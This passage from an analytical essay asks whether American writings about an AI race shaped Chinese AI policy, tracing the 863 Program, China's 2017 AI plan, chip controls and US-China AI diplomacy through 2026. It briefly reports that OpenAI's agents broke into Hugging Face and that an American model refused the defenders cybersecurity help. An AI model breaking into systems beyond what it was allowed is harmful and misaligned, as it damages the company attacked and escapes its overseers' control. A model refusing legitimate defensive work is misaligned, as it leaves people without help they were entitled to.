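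Liu's summary of the letter does not mention Star Wars, which Liu gives as background alongside Eureka, the European research programme, and a Japanese ten-year plan for science and technology. The Shanghai broadcaster Kankanews names the same three programmes in its own account. China's Ministry of Science and Technology says more vaguely on its English website that the scientists wanted to meet "global challenges of new technology revolution and competition". These accounts present Star Wars as one of several foreign programmes that worried Chinese scientists, and Eureka and the Japanese plan were no military threat to China.

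Du Xiangwan, once chief scientist of the 863 Program's laser group, does not mention Star Wars in his 2019 lecture *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展* ("'Two Bombs, One Satellite' and Innovation in Engineering Science"). He credits the 863 Program to the foresight of scientists and politicians and connects its methods to the reform of Chinese science that the government had announced in 1985. Yet he blames American threats for China's decision to build an atomic bomb. He even lists a remark by President Eisenhower about using small nuclear weapons, which dates from March 1955, two months after Mao's decision. He would therefore probably have mentioned Star Wars if he thought it decisive for the 863 Program. But the official history stresses the program's civilian purpose, and a laser scientist may have had reasons not to bring up missile defence.

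Chinese planners designed a broader programme than Star Wars instead of copying it. More than 200 experts reviewed the proposal for over half a year, and on 18 November 1986 the government published an outline covering seven fields. Biotechnology came first, which surprised even biologists, because China's modern biotechnology industry had still produced nothing in 1980. Space, information technology, advanced defence, automation, energy and new materials followed. Space and the defence field, which Kankanews describes as lasers, had the most in common with the American programme. Deng told the planners to combine military and civilian work but put civilian work first.

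The funding shows more urgency. When the planners asked Wang Ganchang how much he needed, he hesitated for a long time and then suggested 200 million yuan a year, or about 3 billion over the 15 years they expected the work to take. According to Liu, the leadership approved 10 billion, more than three times as much. The haste and generous funding suggest fear, but the fear in the scientists' letter was of falling behind for good. They did not argue that an American shield would make Chinese missiles useless.

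They also had an interest in the outcome. All four had worked on the nuclear, missile and satellite programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, and they argued, among other things, that China should use its existing experts and train successors. *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'?* (Feigenbaum 1999) examines how these bomb makers changed Beijing's priorities and institutions. According to the publisher's summary, Feigenbaum's later book on the subject, *China's Techno-Warriors*, tries to explain why a military approach to technology that took shape between 1950 and 1969, when China faced its greatest external threats, survived into perhaps the safest period the country had known since the 1840s.

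If Feigenbaum is right, institutions created out of an earlier fear of attack went on to promote high technology after that fear had faded. In 1985, before the letter, the armed forces began to shift from preparing for an imminent world war to peacetime development. Zhan's claim that the 863 Program sped up this shift is plausible, but the programme cannot have started it.

Other Chinese scientists were already pressing for more ambitious research. China Daily traces the country's space plans to an earlier symposium in Hebei province, where a speaker warned that the gap with other space powers would widen unless the authorities began work soon. Star Wars probably helped the four scientists persuade Deng by making that gap look more dangerous. This effect took three years, though, and came through elderly scientists whom Deng had reason to trust.

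### AlphaGo and the White House reports of 2016

The case for American influence on China's AI plan of July 2017 starts with AlphaGo, a program built to play the board game Go by DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owned. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called the victory a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their approach to AI. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose more sharply after the match than at any other time that year. In April, military thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission attended a workshop on what AlphaGo meant for command and decision-making.

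Popular accounts often credit the wrong AlphaGo match with starting China's AI push. In an excerpt from his book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee calls AlphaGo's match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie a "Sputnik moment" and treats it as the event that set off Beijing's rush into AI. Ding's paper dates this match to May 2016, but it took place in May 2017, two months before the national AI plan came out. By then AI had been one of the state's largest science projects for three months, so the match came too late to have started national planning. It may have strengthened public enthusiasm, although Ding reports that the government stopped news outlets from covering it.

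AlphaGo was a demonstration by a company, so it supports the view that Beijing would notice a breakthrough without an American essay pointing it out. The White House reports are closer to the race writings because they were texts. The Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a strategic plan for research and development in October 2016, and a report on automation and the economy that December. The reports discussed research, regulation and jobs, and did not present AI as a race with China.

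Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* quotes two specialists on how people in China read the American reports. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, said the reports received more attention in China than in the United States, and that readers there took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy. Jeffrey Ding said some Chinese policymakers concluded that the Americans were far ahead in planning for AI and recognising its strategic value. Baidu searches for AI rose again after the first report.

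This is the closest known precedent for what critics of the race writings fear. If Kania is right, Chinese readers treated a set of American documents as evidence of what Washington would do, and some of them worried about it. They also overestimated the documents' importance. Obama had three months left in office when the first report appeared. *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, a New York Times article from February 2018, reported that American experts thought the Trump White House had done little to follow up. Kania told the newspaper that the American documents were "seemingly the impetus" for China's national strategy. She was careful to say "seemingly", since Chinese officials have not publicly explained why they wrote the plan when they did.

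The timing gives her view some support. In July 2016, four months after AlphaGo beat Lee, the government announced 15 science "megaprojects" to run until 2030, none of them on AI. The White House reports came out after that, and in February 2017 the government added a sixteenth project, "Artificial Intelligence 2.0". This suggests that AlphaGo alone was not enough to put AI on the list, although the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which proposed the project, may have needed those months to prepare it.

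### What Beijing had already planned

Other parts of the government had been moving towards AI for some time. In April 2016, according to the Wilson Center (2017), three ministries issued a plan for the robotics industry, which they must have started drafting well before AlphaGo's victory. Four agencies issued a three-year plan for AI under the 2015 Internet Plus programme. Later in 2016, a plan for strategic industries ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks. None of these plans made AI as high a national priority as the 2017 plan did, but they show that officials did not need a White House report to recognise that AI was important.

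Ding also finds precedents for the plan's methods in Chinese science policy. In 2006 the government launched 16 megaprojects, along with a commitment to "indigenous innovation", meaning technology that China develops itself. It had also promoted biotechnology much as it later promoted AI, by gradually raising the field's status, setting up a coordinating body and then committing large sums. The 863 Program spent about 1.5 billion yuan on biotechnology between 1986 and 2000.

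Rivalry between ministries may also have affected the timing. The three-year AI plan had assigned four agencies to promote the industry. The 2017 plan put an implementation office under the science ministry and did not mention the other three. Ding cites a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who thought the science ministry was claiming the field for itself. Officials competing for control of AI would have found American reports that made AI look urgent useful, whether or not the reports frightened them.

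Creemers, Triolo and colleagues reached a similar view in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, soon after translating the plan. Rogier Creemers titled his section "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". A New York Times article, reposted by the Center for a New American Security (2018), compared the plan to the Apollo 11 mission. Creemers's description is better because Apollo had one goal and a deadline, while the Chinese plan covers a whole industry. Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed to the plan's domestic concerns, such as an ageing population and limited resources, which would have troubled Chinese leaders whatever the Americans published.

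### Which parts look American

Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Gregory Allen and Kania, accuses China of copying. The New York Times also found the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to the Obama reports. The resemblance is clearest in the supporting measures. The American research plan had seven priorities, and six of them have fairly close counterparts in the Chinese text:

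| American research plan, October 2016 | Chinese plan, July 2017 |
|---|---|
| Ways for people and AI to work together | Research on "hybrid" intelligence that combines people and machines |
| Ethical, legal and social effects of AI | Laws, regulations and ethical norms |
| Safety and security of AI systems | A system for supervising and evaluating AI safety |
| Shared public data and places to test AI | A platform for basic data and safety testing |
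| Standards and benchmarks | Technical standards and rules on intellectual property |
| The research workforce | Training specialists and retraining workers |

The seventh American priority, long-term investment in research, is too general to be evidence of influence. Some of the other six are not much better evidence, because almost any government writing an AI plan in 2017 would have covered standards, safety and skills. The match is still suggestive, because so many items recur together and Chinese experts certainly knew the American documents.

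A 2017 book by researchers at the technology company Tencent and a think tank under the industry ministry says, in Ding's translation, that China "followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy" and should now move from follower to leader. It calls the United States the forerunner in AI research and says that its every move affects the fate of humanity. This is good evidence that people close to policy used American strategy as a reference point, but the researchers were describing China's plan and may not have helped to write it.

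The plan's most ambitious goals do not come from the Obama reports. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025, as steps towards world leadership by 2030. It also expected AI to play an "irreplaceable" part in maintaining social stability, through uses such as public security. The American research plan set no output targets and gave AI no such role. Chinese planners therefore seem to have added a checklist borrowed from the Americans to a familiar kind of Chinese industrial plan.

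Ding suggests that the American government may have supplied "a potential template" for the plan, but warns in a footnote that this could be mirror-imaging. An American who sees a Chinese plan follow an American one may too easily assume that the American plan caused it. The warning also applies to claims that China acted out of fear of the American plan.

The evidence of a response to American plans is a little stronger for China's armed forces. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping its military lead through new technology. Chinese defence analysts followed it closely, and by Ding's account the military leadership revised its modernisation plans to invest more in AI. China might have to fight the American military, so its planners had an obvious reason to respond to the Third Offset that they did not have with the Obama reports.

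### The plan returns to America

Americans soon cited the Chinese plan to argue for their own efforts. Allen and Kania contrasted Chinese investment with Trump's cuts to federal programmes. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Allen argued that the United States needed a surge of attention and money like the one that followed Sputnik, because China had understood AI's importance first. The National Security Commission on AI made a similar argument in its final report in March 2021. The Washington Times (2021) quoted its warning that "China’s plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans".

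This sequence has most of the parts of a feedback loop. American reports seem to have encouraged a Chinese plan, and Americans then cited the plan as a reason to compete harder. But this did not require either side to misjudge the other's hostility. By 2017 China did aim to lead the world in AI, as the American analysts said.

### The commission that wanted to win

The 2021 commission used the language that the White House had avoided in 2016. In the chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* of its final report, it told the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it".

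In the same chapter, the commissioners wrote that the country with the most resilient and productive economy would be best placed to lead the world. They did not want a complete break with China, and Jodi Xu Klein of the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, gave this point equal weight. She quoted them as saying that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce".

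Evidence of mainland readers is harder to find. Two web searches, one in Chinese, found no mainland translation, analysis or official reply. These searches are too limited to show that none exists, and Chinese research institutes regularly translate American policy documents. At least one scholar, Cai Cuihong, drew on the report in 2025 for her account of mutual dependence.

Chinese policy did not visibly change in response. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021) noted that China's legislature was meeting the same week to consider a five-year plan to make the country less dependent on foreign technology. The Party's Central Committee had approved the plan's main proposals in October 2020, so the commission could not have prompted them. The next notable change in Beijing's language on AI, the Politburo's sentence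 on general AI, came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

The commission could still have influenced Beijing indirectly, through US policy. The commissioners reported that Congress and the executive branch had adopted some of their recommendations before the final report. Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission, also contributed to the chip controls of October 2022, but Beijing's response to those controls is little evidence that anyone there had read the report or cared about its wording.

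### How much three cases can show

The 2016 and 2021 cases count against the idea that American talk of winning drives Chinese policy. The 2016 reports seem to have had an effect without mentioning a race with China, while the 2021 report called for victory and had no effect that outsiders can see. But China had no national AI strategy in 2016 and a detailed one by 2021, so the later report had less to change. The AGI race writings also reached China after it had made its plans, so 2021 is the closer parallel.

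The cases are a poor sample. Star Wars and the Obama reports attract attention because a large Chinese programme followed each of them, and nobody has counted the American initiatives that Beijing ignored. Many of the accounts also come from interested parties. Chinese magazines and broadcasters were celebrating the 863 Program as a national success, and the Americans who wrote about the 2017 plan often wanted Washington to spend more on AI. Governments also produced or commissioned all the American plans and reports involved, so the cases can't show how Beijing would treat an essay by a private author such as Aschenbrenner.

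Beijing acted in similar ways in 1986 and 2017. Both times it spread its money over many fields for well over a decade and did not start a crash project with a single goal. Both times it had help from Chinese experts who had standing with the leadership and wanted more support for their own work. Zhu Songchun's 2023 AGI proposal fits this pattern, although he cited a Chinese precedent.

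## Has Chinese policy changed since 2024 because of the race writings?

Chinese AI policy has changed since Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, but nobody has traced a decision in Beijing to that essay or to any of the other race writings. The government has pushed AI into factories and public services, favoured Chinese chips over American ones, proposed limits on the export of some AI tools and opened a dialogue with Washington. Chinese officials cite American chip controls and sanctions as their grievances.

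### What the claim predicts

If the writings had persuaded Beijing to race, at least some of these signs should have appeared by the end of 2026:

- officials or state media citing the writings as a reason for Chinese policy
- a central project with AGI as its goal
- computing power pooled for that project
- tighter secrecy and travel rules for AI researchers
- stricter control of public discussion of AGI

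Only the citations would point to the writings in particular. The other signs would suggest a race regardless of what started it, so a critic of the writings would still have to rule out other causes.

"AI 2027" can be tested more exactly because it dates China's awakening to mid-2026 and specifies the state's response. In its scenario, the government merges China's AI laboratories, builds a huge data centre with secure housing for researchers beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, and sends the centre more than 80% of the country's new AI chips.

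### The record to December 2026

Chinese officials have had many chances to cite the American essays. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports a Commerce Ministry statement of 1 December 2026 that lists American measures against Chinese AI, including limits on rented computing power, sanctions on start-ups and restrictions on investment. All of these are official acts. Officials seldom reply to private authors, and a reply to Aschenbrenner or Amodei would draw attention to what they wrote about the Party. But a government that wanted to build public support for a race could use Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then offer Beijing terms, much as Americans used China's 2017 plan.

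The closest thing to a central project is the state's growing stake in DeepSeek. Alvin Wang Graylin, reporting for Asia Society on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes the company as partly state-owned, with a valuation that depends on its status as a national champion and on expected state support. DeepSeek regards AGI as a goal, but it also intends to keep publishing its model weights, which a secret national programme would be unlikely to do. Other companies remain separate and compete fiercely. Central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but firms that hope to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt their business there.

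The number of Chinese models has fallen, apparently because of weak revenue rather than a state merger of laboratories like the one in "AI 2027". The Shanghai conference showed more than 100 models in 2025, and by 2026 there were far fewer.

The strongest evidence against a sprint concerns computing power. Graylin found that Chinese companies still trained their best models largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell-class chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. According to Paul Triolo, who also wrote about the conference, Moonshot had allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia. If the Chinese government believed the next year or two would decide the balance of power, it would hardly leave its leading laboratories dependent on rented machines in countries that Washington can pressure.

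Huawei's new system, the Atlas 950, links up to 8,192 of its own chips, but Triolo expects the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecom operators and state companies. He says the government is working with chip designers and the manufacturer SMIC to allocate SMIC's advanced production. This kind of central control would be useful in a race, but any government short of chips might do the same, and there is no sign that one AGI project has first claim on the output.

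The prediction about travel has come closest to being right. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a precedent, since Canada had arrested Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at Washington's request in 2018. The Information, an American technology news site, then reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's parent was holding their passports.

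These reports came within weeks of the excitement over DeepSeek's R1 model, which had given China something valuable to protect. They are consistent with a race, but also with ordinary worry about trade secrets and arrests. The sector also stayed partly open afterwards. At the 2026 conference, laboratory heads talked to American visitors about their plans, and a Huawei engineer explained the technical design of the Atlas 950 to Triolo.

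Open discussion of AGI also continued. Duff found that the American essays were still freely available on the mainland in May 2026. A whole session at the July conference dealt with international cooperation on AGI. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several.

### Did China wake up in mid-2026?

Xi Jinping's appearance at that conference is probably the closest match to the awakening in "AI 2027". It was his first keynote there in the event's nine years, so he did take a more personal interest in AI at about the time the scenario had predicted. But he used the speech to promote openness, safety and the sharing of AI with poorer countries. He also offered 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries. The day before the conference opened, 29 countries had signed the founding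 agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization.

Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society report, thinks that by building its AI strategy on openness, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. This is a reasonable reading of the speech, although a leader who had secretly decided to race might say the same things to foreign guests. Graylin thinks the new organisation is partly meant to spread Chinese standards before the United Nations produces binding rules. So China can compete hard for influence while showing little interest in a sprint to AGI.

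Aschenbrenner predicted that the same signals would alert both governments, and some of those signals had arrived by July 2026. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model that set off an American debate over how to restrict the release of powerful systems, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Beijing responded publicly by talking about safety and supporting open models. So far, the visible Chinese response to very capable American models has been milder than either text predicted, though a few months is a short time for a government to change course, and satellite images or customs records might later reveal something now hidden.

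### Chip controls and the Chinese reply

American chip controls explain more of the change in Chinese policy than any other cause. Triolo's chronology in The Cairo Review begins in October 2022, when Washington first restricted advanced chips and the machines that make them. Washington later changed the performance limits, added companies from across the Chinese semiconductor industry to its blacklist, and in April 2025 banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the earlier rules. By May 2025 Beijing had retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths.

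Washington later allowed some chip sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200, then tightened the rules again. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in third countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the summit.

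Chinese spokespeople reacted quickly to this and other American measures:

| American action | Chinese reply |
|---|---|
| AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries | 16 November: the Foreign Ministry objects to "closed and exclusive small circles" |
| Licences for chips sent to five countries, 16 November | 17 November: the Commerce Ministry threatens countermeasures |
| Official warning to companies about Chinese laws, 30 November | 1 December: the Commerce Ministry calls American restrictions the real source of business risk |
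| Continued chip restrictions and a hearing on smuggling, 3 December | 4 December: the Foreign Ministry warns of a "technological iron curtain" |

The first reply comes from China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) ("Foreign Ministry: The Two Sides Are in Contact about the Leaders' Meeting"), and the last from Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. A spokesperson's job is to answer questions about such measures, so we can infer little about how policy is made from the speed of the replies. The companies' actions are better evidence. Gulf News reports that Alibaba and Tencent told investors that Chinese laboratories would increasingly have to rely on Chinese chips. Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. The new rules had also reportedly slowed work on some Chinese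 models.

Graylin's conversations in Shanghai support the same explanation. Chinese contacts told him that export controls and blacklisting had replaced tariffs as their main grievance. They most often asked for Washington to take companies such as Alibaba and Tencent off its lists, and next most often for access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Business people tend to ask for things that would help their companies, and Washington has no power to withdraw a private essay. But if American writing about an AGI race had become a major concern, they would probably have mentioned it too.

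The drive for self-reliance also began well before the recent essays. Loke traces it to American sanctions on the telecom company ZTE in 2018, after which Xi told leading scientists that China could not buy or beg for core technologies. The November rule gave Chinese companies another reason to follow a policy that was already eight years old.

### DeepSeek and the domestic economy

DeepSeek's success gave officials a reason to guard researchers, but it also persuaded Beijing that open models could win China customers and influence. According to Loke, the government and its advisers put more emphasis on openness after the release of DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024, and articles in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, described open-source AI as one of China's strengths. DeepSeek also made a sprint seem less necessary, since a small company had nearly caught up with the Americans without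 one.

Economic aims explain most of the other policy changes. In TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* ("China's AI Industry Passes $180 Billion"), Wei Wei, an industry ministry official, reports that more than 30% of large manufacturers use AI and that Chinese companies have developed over 400 models of humanoid robot. He values the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. If that figure is measured in the same way as the 2017 plan's trillion-yuan target for 2030, China has passed the target four years early. He also promises support for chips, algorithms, brain-inspired AI and "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave. The last two could matter for AGI, but he mentions them in a speech about manufacturing.

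Local officials have similar priorities. Graylin reports that their superiors judge them on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. An official in Hefei or Wuhan can do well on all four by bringing in a robot factory, while a distant AGI project would mostly help with innovation. *Sharper* (2026), a collection from the American security think tank CNAS, quotes the analyst Ruby Scanlon as saying the government is "really pushing this diffusion agenda", meaning the spread of AI through the economy. That agenda began with the AI+ initiative of March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner's essay.

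### The models and incidents of 2026

American AI systems probably influenced Chinese thinking about security more than American essays did. Triolo reports that Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face came up throughout the Shanghai conference, in public panels and private meetings. The attack was awkward for both countries because Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, in its defence after an American model refused requests for help with cybersecurity.

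Triolo and Graylin differ on how far Chinese officials had moved. Triolo calls Xi's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking, and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that he could have written them himself. Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still mainly meant control of information, and he thinks proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to get far. He sees better prospects for cooperation against people who would use AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Both could be right, since a leader's views can change before the officials who enforce the rules change theirs.

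Xi's speech cannot have been a response to the news that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack, because the conference opened on 17 July and OpenAI reached that conclusion three days later, according to its incident report. Mythos was already known, so it could have influenced him.

The incidents are a more likely cause of Beijing's proposed export controls on AI. The limits officials were weighing in July reportedly covered even some unreleased models. Laboratory leaders nevertheless felt no pressure to close their models, and Graylin suggested that nobody had told them, that ministries disagreed, or that the planned limits were narrower than they sounded.

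By December the third explanation looked best. Gulf News reports that Beijing had proposed controls on AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and could hack. A state that had just seen AI agents break into a company would have an ordinary reason to control hacking tools, and Washington had been debating similar limits on its own models. A state racing to AGI might also start with such rules and widen them later.

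### How foreign ideas enter Chinese regulation

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has given the best account of how a foreign text might influence Chinese rules. He describes a funnel with four layers. A rule usually begins with a real problem in technology or society. The Party's ideology and Xi's priorities then shape the response, as does a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists, think tanks and company researchers argue over what to do. Finally, ministries and Party bodies write the rule. The layers overlap, and an idea can go back and forth between them several times.

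Journalists played a part in China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in 2022. In 2017 the *People's Daily* attacked the news app Toutiao for letting algorithms choose what people read. In 2020 a Chinese magazine published an investigation of delivery apps that gave food couriers nearly impossible deadlines. The rules covered both news feeds and the algorithms that manage workers.

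Foreign ideas can enter at the same point, and people in China often change them in the process. When deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, became a worldwide worry, the technology company Tencent promoted the more neutral term "deep synthesis" (深度合成), which made the technology sound like an industry with legitimate uses. Regulators adopted the term in their 2022 rules. Chinese versions of "AI 2027" similarly dropped the rivalry with China and kept the danger of losing control.

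Sheehan's account therefore suggests that an American race text could affect Chinese regulation by serving as a warning about safety. There is some precedent. In 2024 he described how concern about extreme risks had spread among leading Chinese scientists, some of whom had signed warnings with Western colleagues. That July the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. Aschenbrenner's essay had come out only a month earlier, so it probably had little to do with the decision.

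The process can also be slow. The algorithm rules came more than four years after the first attacks on Toutiao, while the chatbot rules came about eight months after ChatGPT's release. A text published in April 2025 might still influence a rule that appears in 2027. So the absence of an effect by December 2026 is fairly good evidence against a sudden policy change but weaker evidence against a gradual one.

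Sheehan's account is also about regulation. China's top leadership would probably decide whether to start a national AGI project on the advice of trusted scientists, as it did with the 863 Program in 1986. Those advisers could read the American originals, and outsiders would be much less likely to see their advice than the articles and draft rules that Sheehan followed.

### One dialogue with two names

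Official contact on AI increased in 2026, even though race writings are supposed to make cooperation harder. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI.

The new talks began in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during their eighth round of economic and trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the discussion, as Wallstreetcn also reported. Bessent then announced that they had agreed on a hotline for AI security incidents, according to Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) ("US Treasury Secretary: China and the US Will Continue Discussing AI in Shenzhen"). Because these officials led the talks, AI became part of a bargain that also covered tariffs and investment, and was not handled by the generals and security advisers who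 would worry most about a decisive weapon.

Days later Xi visited Washington, and the two governments gave the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and according to press accounts, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". A Xinhua report in the state magazine Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), also keeps to "AI".

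Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains that Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, so the American name is not an admission that the two countries are competing for the prize Aschenbrenner described. The American state broadcaster Voice of America now writes "SI" and explains that most people call it AI. A Chinese analyst who knew the race writings but not this new usage could easily conclude that Washington thought superintelligence had arrived. Beijing's wording avoids that confusion, and it avoids accepting an American term for a field in which China wants to set standards.

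Chinese officials were positive but vague about the talks. A spokesperson called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, referred the reporter to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported. Her answer fits a process run by the economic ministries, though it also let her avoid the question.

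### Did the November meeting take place?

Before Shenzhen, Bessent described a fairly narrow agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would share methods of testing AI and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, while continuing to compete. This resembles the limited incident channel that Qi Haotian had proposed in June, as well as an idea from the Shanghai session on AGI, where participants suggested that rivals could agree on common terms and reporting forms without trusting each other or sharing laws. Their model was the 1972 agreement by which the American and Soviet navies reduced dangerous encounters at sea.

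Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. In June, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had suggested that the two countries extend the 2024 agreement to other strategic weapons, starting with talks between experts.

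But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the meeting, so for now it is an American official's account of a private conversation. Xinhua's version, as Rediff quotes it, has Xi calling on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" and does not mention the military. His wording could cover weapons, but it could equally refer to AI that escapes its developers.

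The separate meeting of officials was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI Dialogue Begins") (United Daily News, 2026). News searches in English and Chinese up to 4 December found no report that it took place. The governments may have postponed it or met without publicity, or the searches may have missed a short notice. Some officials who spoke of an exchange in November may also have meant the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

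### American calls to slow down

Some of the people behind the race writings were asking for more caution by the autumn of 2026. Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". In 2025 Alexandr Wang told Trump that America must win the AI war. In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he warned in an essay that humanity might lose control of superintelligence.

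None of the Chinese statements and articles considered here discusses Amodei's essay or the accord, but we cannot infer from this how many Chinese commentators read them. The views that Graylin heard in July suggest how some might respond. Several people at Chinese laboratories argued that if Americans really cared about safety, they would let China have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it cut back on testing. Others were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would keep its promises. A call for restraint from Amodei would probably draw both objections, since he also wants to deny China advanced chips.

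Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators might do better. Several of Graylin's contacts told him, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for testing AI safety modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su and Jia had criticised proposals to govern AI like nuclear technology, so Chinese experts disagree about this. China also has few evaluators who could do the job Amodei describes. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable, but it builds its own models, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to other developers' models before release.

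Washington's other actions that autumn were less cautious. VOA reports that at the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" superintelligence and boasted of American leadership. The new chip rule took effect the same day. By the end of November, a Chinese official who had taken Amodei's essay as a sign of American restraint would have had good reason to reconsider.

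### Writings, deeds or neither

The main Chinese changes since mid-2024 have different causes, and the American writings have at most an indirect part in them:

| Change in China | Likeliest cause | Connection to the race writings |
|---|---|---|
| Faster move to Chinese chips | American export controls | Indirect, through the ideas behind the controls |
| Travel warnings for AI researchers | DeepSeek's success; fear of leaks and arrests | None known |
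| Targets for using AI across the economy | Domestic economic aims | None |
| Stronger support for open models | American sanctions and DeepSeek | None; it points away from a sprint |
| Proposed controls on AI hacking tools | AI security incidents and the example of American limits | None known |
| Government dialogue on AI | Summit diplomacy and concern about incidents | None known |

The critics of race writing have a strong case only in the first row, which concerns the idea more than the recent texts. Triolo thinks the race to AGI has become a self-fulfilling prophecy, citing DeepSeek's models and Huawei's effort to rebuild the chip industry. These show that China is competing harder, but not that Beijing has accepted the idea of a decisive lead. In 2025, Triolo himself thought that Chinese officials knew this idea but had probably not worked out its implications.

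He makes a stronger case that fear of China reaching AGI first helped produce the October 2022 controls. Since then the writings may have helped sustain that policy, but Washington also had military and commercial reasons for it, and the November 2026 rule was meant to close a gap in existing controls. Without Aschenbrenner's essay, American officials would probably still have noticed that Chinese companies were renting chips they could not buy.

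That rule could still make one of the predictions more likely to come true. Chinese laboratories that trained their models abroad had some independence from Beijing, because they could get good chips without asking the government. If they now have to bring that work home, they will depend on Chinese chips, and Beijing already helps decide who gets SMIC's advanced production. That would make it much easier for officials to pool computing power for an AGI project if they later wanted to.
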